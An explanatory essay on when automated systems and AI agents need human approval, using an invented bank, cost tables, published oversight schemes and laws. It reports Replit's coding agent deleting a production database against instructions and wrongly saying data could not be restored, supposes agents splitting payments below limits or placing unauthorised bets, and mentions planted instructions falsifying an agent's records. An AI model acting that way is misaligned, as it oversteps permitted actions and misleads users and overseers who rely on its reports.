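# Human Approval of High-Stakes Automated Actions: When to Require It, How to Limit It, and What to Tell Users About Delays

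## What an approval step is and what it costs

An approval step is a point at which an automated system must wait for a person's agreement before it acts. A bank may require one for payments that look like fraud, an employer for expense claims, and a software company for any command that could delete a database. Interest in approval steps has grown with AI agents, which are programs that use language models to run commands, send messages and spend money on someone's behalf. *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, Cloudflare's guide for developers who build agents on its platform, lists financial approvals, content moderation, bulk changes to data and changes to access rights among the common uses.

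Hardly any system stops for approval of every action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats this as impossible once agents carry out long chains of actions, and busy banks faced the same limit well before AI agents existed. Most organisations build a threshold rule, which sends an action to a person only if it meets a stated condition, such as an amount above £5,000, a particular type of action, or a high risk score. If the condition is a score, the cut-off is the value above which the system stops. A held case is an action or decision waiting for a person.

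### One transfer, from proposal to message

Suppose a bank customer asks, at 10.14 on a weekday morning, to send £1,400 to a builder she has never paid before. The bank's software checks that she has the money and gives the transfer a risk score, which estimates how likely it is to be fraudulent. Most customers' transfers score low, and the money leaves within seconds. Hers scores above the cut-off because the payee is new and the sum is large for her account. The transfer is now a proposal that the software cannot carry out alone.

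The hold is simple to program. In Cloudflare's sample program for expense claims, the software checks the amount, reports the claim as pending and waits up to seven days for an answer. The agent need not keep running in the meantime, so a wait can last for months. A British bank has less time, because it must normally get the money to the payee's account by the end of the next business day. Rules in force since 30 October 2024 let it take up to four business days, but only where it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British payment firms, explains these rules in *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024). It adds that an unusual payment is a reason to ask questions but is not automatically suspicious.

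At 10.31 a reviewer opens the case, looks at the payee, the amount and the account's recent history, and perhaps rings the customer. In a complaint that reached the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, HSBC said that in such conversations its staff ask what the payment is for, who the beneficiary is and what has been happening on the account, and warn about scams. The reviewer then releases or refuses the transfer, and the software records the decision and either sends the money or cancels the order. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) breaks this process into four operations: pause the action, show the reviewer the context, record the decision, and resume according to it.

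It may also happen that nobody answers. When the seven days run out in Cloudflare's sample, the program reports an error and outputs a message that it is escalating the claim to a manager. An escalation policy specifies in advance who decides a held case, by when, and what happens if nobody does.

The customer sees only one or two messages during this process. A delay notice, which the law requires in some cases, explains that the bank has held her transfer, why, and what happens next. At 10.37 another message confirms that the bank has sent the money.

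### Approval, live monitoring and later review

A person can supervise an automated system without delaying its actions, for example by watching transfers go out on a screen with the power to stop one, or by reading yesterday's log. Approval is usually called "human in the loop" and live monitoring "human on the loop", but people use both terms loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the metaphor with a causal question: would the system still produce its output if the person did nothing?

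With an approval step, the person is a gate, in their terms, and the transfer waits for as long as the reviewer is at lunch. Under live monitoring, the transfer goes out by default, and the person is a switch who can stop or redirect the process. Review afterwards can only change future decisions, for instance by adjusting the system's settings or prompting its developers to retrain it.

A sign-off is a gate if the action cannot take effect without it, even if the sign-off is routine. Two designs can look the same on a reviewer's screen but differ in this respect. One sends the payment only if the reviewer approves, while the other sends it in ten minutes unless the reviewer objects. A well-known scale of automation puts them at levels 5 and 6, as if the veto window were only a little more automatic. Baum and Laux hold that they differ in kind, which seems right. If the reviewer falls ill,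 the first design holds up legitimate payments and the second lets fraudulent ones through.

Reviewing an action after it happens can still be useful. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) is a three-month study of tutors who read records of conversations between students and an AI system and gave feedback on its answers. The tutors could work at their own pace, and their feedback could improve later answers, though a poor answer had already reached the student. Catching errors late is tolerable for homework help, but much less so when a fraudster has already moved the money on.

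According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approving each decision gives the strongest control but is the slowest method, and it turns into rubber-stamping as volume rises. Monitoring preserves speed, but the people doing it become less vigilant over time. The Singapore Consensus therefore recommends mixing the methods according to how risky and how reversible an action is. One common mixture uses what Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, call escalation triggers. The agent runs on its own and stops for a person only when it meets certain signals, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence. A bank with a risk score does the same when its reviewers approve only the transfers above a cut-off. A weekly check of customers' fraud reports could show that the cut-off is in the wrong place.

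### A bank that holds 300 transfers a day

The bank, and every figure in the table, is an invention for illustration.

| Quantity | Figure |
|---|---|
| Transfers in an eight-hour day | 10,000 |
| Fraudulent transfers among them | 20 |
| Transfers held for review | 300 |
| Fraudulent transfers among those held | 15 |
| Loss when a fraudulent transfer goes through | £2,000 |
| One review | 6 minutes, £5 |
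| Cost of waiting to an honest customer | £3 |
| Honest held transfers that reviewers wrongly refuse | 2% |
| Cost of one wrongful refusal | £50 |

The probability of harm is the share of cases of a given kind that turn out to be harmful. For a transfer picked at random, it is 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. For a transfer held because of its risk score, it is 15 in 300, or 5%. A held transfer is therefore 25 times as likely to be fraudulent as an average one, but 19 out of 20 held customers are honest. That share is high mostly because fraud is rare, though many people see it as a sign of a bad rule.

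Missed harm is the harmful actions that go ahead. In this example, five fraudulent transfers a day score below the cut-off and go out without review, which costs £10,000 however good the reviewers are. Reviewers may also mistakenly approve some of the 15 fraudulent transfers that are held. The catch rate is the share of harmful held cases that reviewers stop. If they stopped 12 of the 15, the catch rate would be 80%, and the day's missed harm would be eight transfers, worth £16,000.

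A false hold is a harmless case that the system held for review. The bank has 285 a day. A false hold differs from a wrongful refusal because in most cases the payment still goes through, a little late. Lowering the cut-off reduces missed harm but adds false holds.

The two errors rarely do equal harm. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), a study of software that decides which of a coding agent's actions need approval, scores a needless stop at 1 and releasing an action the software should have blocked at 50. Turan chose that ratio rather than measuring it. In the bank, a false hold costs £9 on average (£5 for the review, £3 for the wait, and a 2% chance of a £50 refusal), while a missed fraud costs £2,000. The best cut-off depends on the ratio between these costs.

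The invented figure of £2,000 is close to the average loss from authorised push payment fraud, in which criminals trick a victim into sending the money. British losses were £576.4 million in 2025 (Payment Expert, 2026) across 248,070 cases (Neopay), or about £2,300 a case. Both totals come from UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). The match is loose because UK Finance, the banking trade body, counts defrauded accounts rather than individual transfers. The 300 holds are well above the real rate. In *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), the Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC) reports an official estimate that between 0.04% and 0.24% of payments raise a potential fraud alert. The invented bank holds 3%, more than twelve times the upper figure.

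### What the approval step costs

Approval has four costs: reviewers' time, waiting by people whose cases are harmless, wrongful refusals, and false reassurance when the review is weak.

Three hundred six-minute reviews take 30 hours, a full day's work for nearly four people, and cost £1,500. Reviewing all 10,000 transfers would take 1,000 hours and cost £50,000, which is more than the £40,000 that would be lost to the 20 frauds without any review. Reviewers may also become less reliable as they review more. Turan simulated a reviewer who is reliable for the first 25 reviews and gets steadily worse after that. When the software sent this reviewer every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent 64% of actions. The decline is plausible, but Turan assumed it, so the result is not a finding about real reviewers. Turan also excludes bank fraud from the argument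 because the truth eventually becomes known in such cases and a bank can measure whether its staff or its software predicts better, though fraud reviewers presumably tire like any others.

Waiting costs the 285 honest customers £855 in total, an average of £3 each, but the amount can vary widely between customers. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's 2024 decision *DRN-5004582*, a small business had lost about £8,000 to a telephone scam, and HSBC's automated system then repeatedly held its genuine payments to new payees. HSBC said each check took about 15 minutes, while the owner said two to three hours on the phone. He first estimated the lost business at over £1,000 a year and later at £40,000, a figure he admitted he had thrown in to end the matter. The ombudsman sympathised but rejected the complaint, because the bank had a duty to guard against fraud and the owner had produced no evidence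 of loss.

People other than the bank bear much of this cost. According to the FCA, a firm that uses the longer delay must repay interest and charges that the customer directly incurs because of it, but not wider losses such as a missed investment. A bank that counts only what it pays itself will therefore tend to hold too many transfers. The extent of the harm across the country is uncertain. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that stronger fraud controls appear to have made some payments harder to complete, but it found limited evidence of material wider harm to consumers or businesses. The RPC notes that delays may hurt small and medium-sized businesses more than large ones.

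Wrongful refusals are few. At 2% of 285, there are between five and six a day, costing £285 on average. Each one affects a single customer, who has to find another way to pay and may miss a deadline. The number also depends on the reviewers' habits. A team that refused whenever it was in doubt would look careful, but if it wrongly refused 10%, the daily cost would be £1,425, almost as much as the reviewing. At 2%, time, waiting and refusals cost £2,640 a day in total, which is covered by stopping two frauds.

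False reassurance is harder to measure, because a weak review takes the same six minutes as a good one and leaves the same entry in the log. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warns that organisations and the people their systems affect both tend to assume that a reviewer will catch whatever goes wrong, and that organisations may then neglect testing. One of its examples is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. Its providers relied on oncologists to notice bad recommendations, but many oncologists had neither the time nor the understanding of the system to challenge it.

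Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that policymakers mistakenly respond to worries about what an algorithm cannot do by adding a person, and seldom consider how differently the two behave together than alone. One reason the combination disappoints is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking. *Humanwashing* (2026) points out that the law can make things worse when rules apply only to fully automated decisions, because an organisation then has an incentive to claim a human in the loop without saying what that human does.

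Sometimes the fault is in the software and the reviewer could not have helped. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes approval steps that record a reviewer's click but give it no effect on the action that follows. Its author audited their own approval queue and found that it failed.

Suppose the bank's reviewers stopped only three of the 15 fraudulent transfers they saw. The step would save £6,000 and cost £2,640, so it would still appear worthwhile. A manager who believed that reviewers stopped nearly all of the 15 would see little reason to improve the risk score or retrain the staff, even though 17 frauds a day were going through at a total cost of £34,000.

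## Deciding which actions a person must approve

The invented bank's approval step can save more money than it costs, but a cheaper safeguard might have stopped the same frauds. Before adding such a step, a designer needs to know whether anyone can undo the action and for how long, how much harm it could do and to whom, whether the reviewer has information the system lacks, whether there is time to wait, and whether a cheaper safeguard would work as well. Asking these questions in order saves work, because if an action can do little harm and someone can still reverse it a week later, the designer doesn't need to find out what a reviewer might know about it.

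### Undoing the action

Many actions can be undone for a limited time. Gmail can delay an outgoing email for up to 30 seconds so the sender can cancel it, and many file-storage services keep deleted files for about a month. The undo period has to be longer than the time people take to notice a mistake. A month is long enough for a folder that an accountant opens every week, but not for one she opens once a year.

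Payments are hard to undo. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a proposed design for controlling agents while they run, treats finance as the field where repairing a completed action matters most, because executed payments are irreversible. In a fraud case, a bank can ask the receiving bank to return the money, but this works only if the fraudster hasn't moved it.

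Even a successful reversal may leave some consequences in place. If an agent deletes a patient's record, the clinic can restore it from a backup, but it may already have given the patient's appointment to someone else. The Singapore Consensus mentions a proposal by Google Cloud for "agent undo stacks", which bundle an agent's actions so that someone can reverse them together. This would help if the agent had made twenty linked changes to a database, but not if one of its actions had been to post a letter.

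### How much harm, and to whom

The expected harm of an action is the probability that it is harmful multiplied by the loss if it is. For an average transfer at the invented bank, that is 0.2% of £2,000, or £4. Reviewers who catch 80% of harmful transfers would save £3.20 of this on average, but holding the transfer would cost about £9. For a transfer that the bank holds because of its risk score, the expected harm is £100, and reviewers would save £80 of it for the same £9.

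Expected harm is a poor guide when the worst case is ruinous. Most firms could absorb 500 losses of £2,000 over several years more easily than a single loss of £1 million, though the total is the same. It can therefore make sense to require approval for an action that has a very small chance of causing a disaster, even if the expected harm is slightly too low to justify it.

The organisation that decides which actions need approval may not be the one that loses money when an action goes wrong. Fortune (2026) gives the example of a customer who asks an AI agent to change $10,000 into Canadian dollars by the end of the day. The agent misreads the instruction, places an unauthorised bet with borrowed money and loses everything. According to the article, nobody has to pay the customer back. That is probably too sweeping, because the customer might have a claim under contract or consumer law,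 though pursuing it could take months. Researchers from Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and elsewhere have proposed an Agentic Risk Standard to protect customers in such cases. It draws on insurance and on escrow, in which a third party holds the money until both sides have done what they promised.

Compensation weakens the case for requiring approval where money can repair the harm. It also gives whoever pays it a reason to prevent the harm. British banks have had to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment fraud since October 2024, so the hypothetical bank would bear those losses itself.

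### What the reviewer can add

A reviewer who sees only the data the software used can do little more than repeat its calculation. The bank's reviewer can phone the customer, who may explain that the builder did her neighbour's roof, or that a man from "the bank's security team" told her to move the money today. Neither fact is in the account's history. If the bank banned phone calls to save time, it would lose much of the benefit of the review, however careful its staff were.

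The user of a personal AI agent is often the best-informed reviewer of its actions. She knows, for example, which hotel she meant by "the usual one". But she may not know whether a command will overwrite a system file, in which case her approval of it doesn't protect anyone.

Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, argues in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that a bank should be able to explain what risk each checkpoint reduces. Pan thinks a large transfer to a new counterparty may need human judgement, while an agent assembling documents within tight permissions may not. The article is an opinion piece with no original data, and MongoDB has a commercial interest in automation. Still, Pan is right to ask for evidence of where reviewers catch material problems, where they change the proposed action, and where they only add delay.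 Pan accepts that a checkpoint may be worth keeping for accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene. The law may also require a person to be involved, whether or not that person adds information.

### When waiting does the harm

Some automatic actions protect people, and a pause for approval would defeat their purpose. An implantable defibrillator monitors a patient's heart and gives a shock within seconds of detecting a dangerous rhythm. The patient could die before a cardiologist had looked at the trace, so doctors accept that the device will occasionally give an unnecessary shock, which is painful and frightening. The cardiologist exercises judgement earlier, when choosing the device's settings.

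American health insurers often require prior authorisation, which means a doctor must get the insurer's approval before a treatment for it to be covered. Federal law bars insurers from requiring this for emergency services. They can still review the claim afterwards, when any remaining dispute is about money.

Attacks on computers can be as urgent. Suppose malicious software on an employee's laptop is encrypting 1,000 files a minute, and the engineer on call takes 15 minutes to answer. The malicious software will encrypt 15,000 files before anyone approves disconnecting the laptop. Disconnecting it by mistake might lose the employee an hour of work, and anyone can reconnect it, so the security software should disconnect it first and request approval afterwards. The choice is harder if the machine runs patient monitors in a hospital, because disconnecting it could also hurt someone. The hospital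 then has to decide in advance which machines the software may disconnect without approval.

The bank's hold works on the same principle. The software stops the £1,400 payment at once, without a person's approval, because a hold is easy to lift and a fraudulent payment is hard to recover. If the bank required a person to approve every action that affects a customer, including holds, fraudulent payments would go through while the holds waited for approval.

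### Cheaper safeguards

| Safeguard | Does the action wait? | Effect on the loss | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | No, but the system blocks anything above the limit | Caps it | Small losses add up below the cap |
| Undo period | No | Reverses it if someone notices in time | Effects outside the system remain |
| Restricted test environment | Until the test is over | Confines mistakes to a copy | A copy cannot stand in for real recipients |
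| Second automated check | For a moment | Prevents the errors it can detect | It may miss the same cases as the first |
| Audit afterwards | No | Reduces later losses | The first loss stands |
| Approval step | For minutes or days | Prevents what the reviewer catches | Cost, delay and tired reviewers |

A spending limit suits an agent that buys many small things. If a company gives its agent a card with £200 a week on it, the company can lose at most £200 a week, and nobody has to review the purchases. But the limit also blocks a sensible purchase of £250, so the company can have the agent ask a person to approve only purchases above the limit.

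A restricted environment limits an agent's access instead of its budget. *Agent-Native Applications* cites several examples, including NVIDIA's OpenShell, which isolates an agent from the rest of the computer and restricts the files, passwords and network connections it can reach. If an agent works on a copy of a database, its mistakes there do little harm. But applying the finished change to the real database may need approval, even if none of the agent's experiments did.

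A second automated check is practical to run on every case. British banks, for example, compare the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account. This catches a mistyped account number but not a fraudster who gave the victim the correct name. Automated checks can also come before a human one. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, a guide for customers of Amazon's cloud service, recommends filtering out clear policy violations automatically so that reviewers receive only the ambiguous cases. Some coding agents, including Claude Code, use an automated checker in place of many requests for the user's approval.

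Human approval is worth requiring only if it prevents enough of the harm that these safeguards miss. Suppose the bank introduces an automated check that stops nine of the 15 frauds among its held transfers. Reviewers who catch 80% of the remaining six save £9,600 a day at a cost of about £2,600, so their work is still worthwhile. If the automated check stopped 14 of the 15, the reviewers would save only £1,600 a day on average, and the bank would be better off without them even though they still caught frauds at the same rate.

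An audit afterwards is best for small, repeated mistakes. If an agent misclassifies 3% of office expenses, someone who reads a hundred entries at the end of the month can spot the pattern and correct all the misclassified expenses.

### What oversight costs a bank

Pan supports the argument for selective approval with a figure from the consultancy McKinsey: human oversight accounted for 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a banking customer-service agent. The figure comes from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, which attributes another 20 to 25% to tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for their models.

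The figure describes one kind of agent, which performs a customer-service task in banking, and McKinsey writes that token costs "frequently" fall in that range. In the text, McKinsey does not explain how many banks or agents the estimate covers, or how it arrived at the estimate. The estimate also excludes fixed costs, such as cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. Oversight includes more than approval, so readers cannot tell from the figure how much of the money was spent on reviews that made a customer wait.

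If the split is roughly right, halving the cost of oversight would cut variable costs by 35 to 37.5%, compared with 10 to 12.5% for halving the price of tokens. McKinsey therefore advises companies to redesign their processes so that fewer cases need a person, and to simplify the remaining reviews. When agents open bank accounts, it expects risk and business experts to review 10 to 20% of the runs.

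Oversight may account for a large share of the cost partly because automation has made everything else cheap, so a large share does not prove waste. In the same article's illustrative example, opening an account takes five to seven agents and two to four teams of people overseeing them, yet the total cost per customer falls from $50–$150 to $10–$30.

### Turning the tests into conditions

Software cannot observe whether an action is serious and hard to undo, so the designer bases the threshold rule on conditions that the software can observe at the time and that usually accompany such actions.

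The simplest approach is to require approval for certain types of action. LatticeFlow AI, a company that assesses AI systems, gives financial transactions, data deletion, external communications and changes to system configuration as examples of actions that should wait for a person's approval. Such a list is easy to explain and program, but it treats deleting a temporary file the same as deleting the customer database. It can also miss actions with the same effect as a listed one. For example, an agent can destroy data without using a delete command by overwriting every row with blanks.

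A payment's amount is a better guide to how much harm it could do, but it doesn't show how likely that harm is. A £5,000 limit holds a company's payroll for approval every month but lets through a £900 transfer that takes most of a pensioner's savings. If nobody revises the limit, inflation also pushes more and more ordinary payments above it.

Holding payments to new recipients, or actions in unfamiliar situations, adds human review where past data is least helpful. The obvious drawback is that it delays honest people doing something for the first time, such as paying a builder. A patient fraudster can also persuade a victim to send £10 on Monday, so that by Thursday the payee is no longer new. The bank can reduce this risk by treating a payee as unfamiliar until several weeks have passed, or until the customer has sent a comparable sum. With AI agents, often nobody has recorded what normal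 behaviour looks like. Boksic (2026), in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, points out that an organisation without such a baseline cannot detect anomalies. Boksic writes for a company that sells monitoring software, but the point is still valid.

Some organisations require approval only for adverse decisions. An insurer might pay claims that look valid automatically and send every proposed refusal to a person. Reviewers can then focus on the people a mistake would hurt most, and everyone else is spared the wait. However, nobody checks for mistaken payments, so a dishonest claimant only has to get past the software. It can also be hard to decide which decisions count as adverse. A borrower who is offered a loan at twice the usual interest rate may feel refused, even though the lender approved the loan.

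Random sampling does not depend on anyone's guess about where harm will occur, but it is a very inefficient way to prevent harm. The invented bank releases 9,700 transfers a day without review, and five of them are fraudulent. If reviewers checked 100 of these at random, at £5 each, they would find one fraud about every 19 working days. Each £2,000 fraud would cost about £9,700 to find, even if reviewers never missed one. The sample is useful for finding what the other conditions miss, and the bank can usually do those checks after the transfers have gone out.

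Most real rules combine conditions, and the choice between "and" and "or" can greatly change how many actions a person must review. Suppose 600 of the bank's transfers in a day are above £1,000, 500 go to new payees, and 120 are both. Requiring both conditions would send 120 transfers to reviewers, or 12 hours of work, while requiring either one would send 980, or 98 hours. But a fraudster could avoid the narrower rule by sending £1,000 or less or by using an existing payee. A risk score is somewhat less rigid because it weighs many signs at once, but it is harder to explain to a customer or a reviewer.

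### Splitting an action to stay below the limit

Anyone who knows the limit can try to stay under it. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the federal government. Customers don't have to wait for approval, but they have the same incentive to stay under the limit. A person can try to avoid the report by depositing $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday. American law calls this structuring and makes it a crime even when the money is legitimate. Dennis Hastert, a former Speaker of the House of Representatives, pleaded guilty in 2015 to withdrawing cash in smaller amounts to evade the requirement.

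The rule also requires a bank to add up transactions it knows were made by or for the same person on the same business day. Four deposits of $3,000 on a Monday therefore count as $12,000. Deposits spread over a week can still avoid the automatic report, so banks also have to look for suspicious patterns. The $10,000 figure dates from the early 1970s, and American prices have risen more than sevenfold since, so the reports now cover many transactions that would once have been far too small to report.

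An AI agent could split a payment without intending to deceive anyone. Suppose an agent has to pay a £5,400 invoice and the system stops any payment above £5,000. If smaller payments go through, an agent that keeps trying until it succeeds may send six payments of £900. A rule applied to each payment separately would not stop any of them. A rule that adds up the past week's payments to the same recipient would stop the sixth, but only after £4,500 had been paid.

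The running total has to measure the harm that the actions could do together. For payments, it should cover every account and agent that the same person or company controls, because six agents that each send £900 send £5,400 in total. For deletions, it should count rows rather than commands, because a thousand commands that remove a hundred rows each are as destructive as one command that removes 100,000. Adding up actions over a longer period catches those that are split up more slowly, but it also holds payments from more customers who simply pay the same supplier often.

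### Three published schemes

AWS, the Singapore Consensus and the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) each offer a scheme for deciding when an AI agent should stop. The scheme from MAS, Singapore's central bank and financial regulator, is called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR).

| Scheme | Possible treatments | What decides between them |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Run alone; run and notify; wait for approval | Impact and reversibility |
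| Singapore Consensus, Principle 10 | Approval; live monitoring; batch review; AI-assisted oversight | Risk, reversibility and sensitivity |
| SAFR | Deny; escalate to a person; execute; execute and monitor | Reversibility, financial size, effect on customers, regulatory sensitivity and novelty |

The AWS scheme is the easiest to apply. Low-risk, reversible actions run without approval, medium-risk actions proceed while an operator is notified, and anything high-risk or irreversible waits for a person's approval. AWS recommends enforcing these tiers outside the agent, at the point where it tries to act, so that they apply even if the agent fails to follow them. The top tier is very large because it includes every irreversible action, even those with little risk. On a literal reading, a person would have to approve every routine email to a supplier, because a sent email is irreversible.

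Principle 10 of the Singapore Consensus offers a range of oversight methods rather than a single rule. Its companion report on agents recommends loosening approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, an approach it calls graduated autonomy. This is sensible for frequent, minor actions but risky for rare and severe ones, because a clean record is weaker evidence than people tend to assume. If an agent has made no mistakes in 300 independent attempts, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1% (statisticians' "rule of three" divides three by the number of attempts to get an approximate 95% upper limit). That rate may be acceptable for filing receipts but not for deleting databases. If the record comes from easy cases, the error rate on harder ones could be higher still.

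According to the same report, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) lists four triggers for human approval: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and boundaries that the user has set. Such lists rarely include user-set boundaries, which are easy to offer. For example, a customer who never sends more than £300 could ask her bank to stop any larger payment. In its framework for agents, IMDA also calls for regular audits of the human oversight itself.

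SAFR, published on 3 July 2026, is the most detailed of the three. MAS developed it with eight companies: Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorganChase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa (PYMNTS, *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*). MAS is a regulator, but the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that the framework is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect.

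Under SAFR, an agent first submits a structured record of what it proposes to do, why, and on what evidence. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains that the system then confirms the agent's identity, compares the proposal with the institution's rules, chooses one of the four treatments and writes the decision to a log designed to reveal tampering. According to Fintech News Singapore, the "observe" treatment lets the action proceed but flags it for monitoring. This resembles the AWS "notify" tier. No AWS tier is equivalent to "deny", although AWS's automated filter does some of the same work. The "deny" treatment is useful because a bank should not ask a tired reviewer to approve something the bank would never allow.

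According to Boksic, the white paper acknowledges that an attacker who has planted instructions in the agent's input could make the agent's own record false but consistent. The institution therefore needs independent evidence of what the agent did. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that customers and business partners cannot tell from controls on individual actions what the agent may do overall. It proposes supplementing these controls with a published profile of the agent's permissions.

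All three schemes are based mainly on how serious an action is and whether someone can reverse it. None includes a separate criterion for whether the reviewer knows something the system does not, though AWS comes close by reserving human attention for ambiguous cases. A bank could therefore follow any of them and still send its most dangerous actions to reviewers who cannot tell which ones to approve.

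### A deleted database and a drafted email

Suppose a coding agent proposes to delete the production database that holds a company's customer orders. The company backs up the database at 2 a.m. each day, and the agent acts at 4 p.m. If the deletion is a mistake, the company can restore everything except the last 14 hours of orders, as long as the backup works and the agent has not deleted it too. Customers would bear part of the loss. The deletion is almost never urgent, and an engineer is likely to know something the agent does not, such as that the finance department still uses the database at the end of each quarter.

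Deleting a production database meets every test for approval except the last. A simpler safeguard may work better, because most coding agents never need to delete one and the company can withhold the permission. If deletion is sometimes necessary, the system can first disconnect the database and keep it for 30 days. Approval is then a sensible extra precaution before the final removal, and the company will need it so rarely that reviewers should have time to check each request properly.

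In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software businesses, reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his production database after he told it to make no further changes. Nothing in the system enforced his instruction, so it did not work as an approval step. The agent also told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive responded by announcing an automatic separation between development and production databases. This separation protects users even while they sleep, whereas a request for approval would protect them only by stopping the work until morning.

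Drafting an email is at the other extreme. The draft harms nobody, the user can delete it, and she will normally read it before she sends it. If the agent asked for approval before it started writing, she would learn nothing useful from the request. She already approves the email by deciding to send it, when she can see the exact words and the address.

If the agent can send email, the need for approval depends on what the message contains and who receives it. An email confirming lunch with a colleague can't be unsent, but a mistake would require only an apology. A message to 40,000 customers, or one with a salary spreadsheet attached, could do serious damage within a minute. A reasonable rule would let the agent reply without approval to people the user already writes to, but require the user's approval for attachments, new outside recipients and anything that goes to more than, say, 20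 people. The rule should count recipients over the whole day, because otherwise the agent could reach all 40,000 customers in batches of 20.

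## Where the law requires a person to decide

Sometimes the law requires a person's involvement whatever the costs and benefits. An insurer in California may not let software refuse a treatment on medical grounds, even if the software makes fewer mistakes than the insurer's doctors. A British lender may let software refuse a loan, but a person must review the refusal if the applicant asks. From December 2027, an EU employer that uses AI to rank job applicants will need someone who can overrule the system and stop it, though the law won't require anyone to check every ranking.

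A designer has to know which of these duties applies, because meeting one does not meet the others. The Californian rule comes from *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), or SB 1120. The right to a review afterwards comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, and from the British version of that law. The duty to let people oversee and stop a system comes from Article 14 of the EU's AI Act.

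| Law | What a person must be able to do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1120, California | Decide every refusal on medical grounds before it takes effect | In force since January 2025 |
| GDPR Article 22, EU | Review an automated decision if the person affected asks | In force; amendments under negotiation |
| UK GDPR Articles 22A–22D | The same, but the law permits automation more widely | In force since 5 February 2026 |
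| AI Act Article 14, EU | Understand, overrule and stop a high-risk system | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

### Refusals that only a clinician may make

SB 1120 covers decisions about "medical necessity", meaning whether a patient's condition justifies the treatment a doctor has requested. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may refuse or change such a request. Software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on these grounds. The clinician must consider the requesting doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. A refusal sent to the doctor must include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for it.

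The bill is more lenient about approvals. Any of the insurer's reviewing staff may approve a request, and the ban on software does not mention approvals. Some doubt remains about whether software may approve requests, because another sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" to clinicians. Colorado's HB26-1139, which the governor signed in 2026, appears clearer. According to a sponsor quoted in EIN Presswire's *Polis Signs Bill to Strengthen AI Guardrails in Healthcare*, insurers can use AI to speed up approvals but not as the only means of denying coverage.

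The word "delay" could also cause trouble. Suppose an insurer's software approves easy requests at once and queues the rest for a doctor. This is an ordinary threshold rule, but it makes some patients wait because of the software's assessment of their medical need. The insurer could reply that the same law gives it up to five business days for a routine request, so a wait within that limit is allowed. That seems the better reading, since any review by a doctor takes some time, but the text does not settle it.

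Other states have passed similar laws, but the wording differs. Since July 2026, Iowa has not allowed AI to be the sole basis for refusing a request on medical grounds. Utah's law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires whoever refuses a request to exercise independent medical judgement and not to rely solely on recommendations from another source. National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) describes both laws. An Oklahoma bill, still pending in July, would require a qualified professional to review each decision but not to exercise independent judgement, as Mondaq's *State Legislatures Consider Oversight Of Artificial Intelligence In Health Insurance Decisions* points out. A reviewer who always followed the software could therefore comply with the Oklahoma bill but would break Utah's law, although the violation would be hard to prove.

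State laws also don't protect many patients, because most American workers with insurance through their employer are in self-funded plans, where the employer pays the claims itself. Federal law generally exempts these plans from state insurance rules. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) explains that they must still give claims a "full and fair" review, but that regulators have not said what this means when software does the reviewing. The rule for private Medicare plans is clearer and requires a health professional to review any denial based on medical necessity.

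In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order seeking to limit state regulation of AI. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that the order cannot override state laws. The administration has also asked Congress for a law that would override them but leave some consumer protections to the states. KFF says it is an open question whether the insurance rules would survive.

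### A right to ask for a person afterwards

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, meaning one with no meaningful human involvement, if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the example of an online credit application that is refused automatically. People do not have to invoke this right for it to apply, because the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle.

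An organisation may still automate the decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In each case the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The preamble gives fraud monitoring as an example of what the law may authorise, so an EU bank that automatically refused suspicious payments would first look for a national law that allowed it.

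The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, deals with an obvious way round the prohibition. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the scores to lenders. After SCHUFA supplied negative information about a woman known as OQ, a lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. It told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that the lenders made the decisions, not SCHUFA.

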